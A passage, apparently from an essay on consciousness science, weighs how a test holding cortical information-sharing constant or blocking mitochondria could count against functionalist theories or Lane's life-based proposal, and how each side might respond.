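The researchers would therefore have to keep constant only the signals that are enough for consciousness under a particular functional theory, such as the wide sharing of information across the cortex. If volunteers had that pattern and reported no experience, that would be strong evidence against the theory. If they reported normal experience with their mitochondria blocked, that would be evidence against Lane's proposal. A functionalist could respond to the first result by proposing a different pattern, and a life-mind theorist could respond to the second by proposing a different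 living process.
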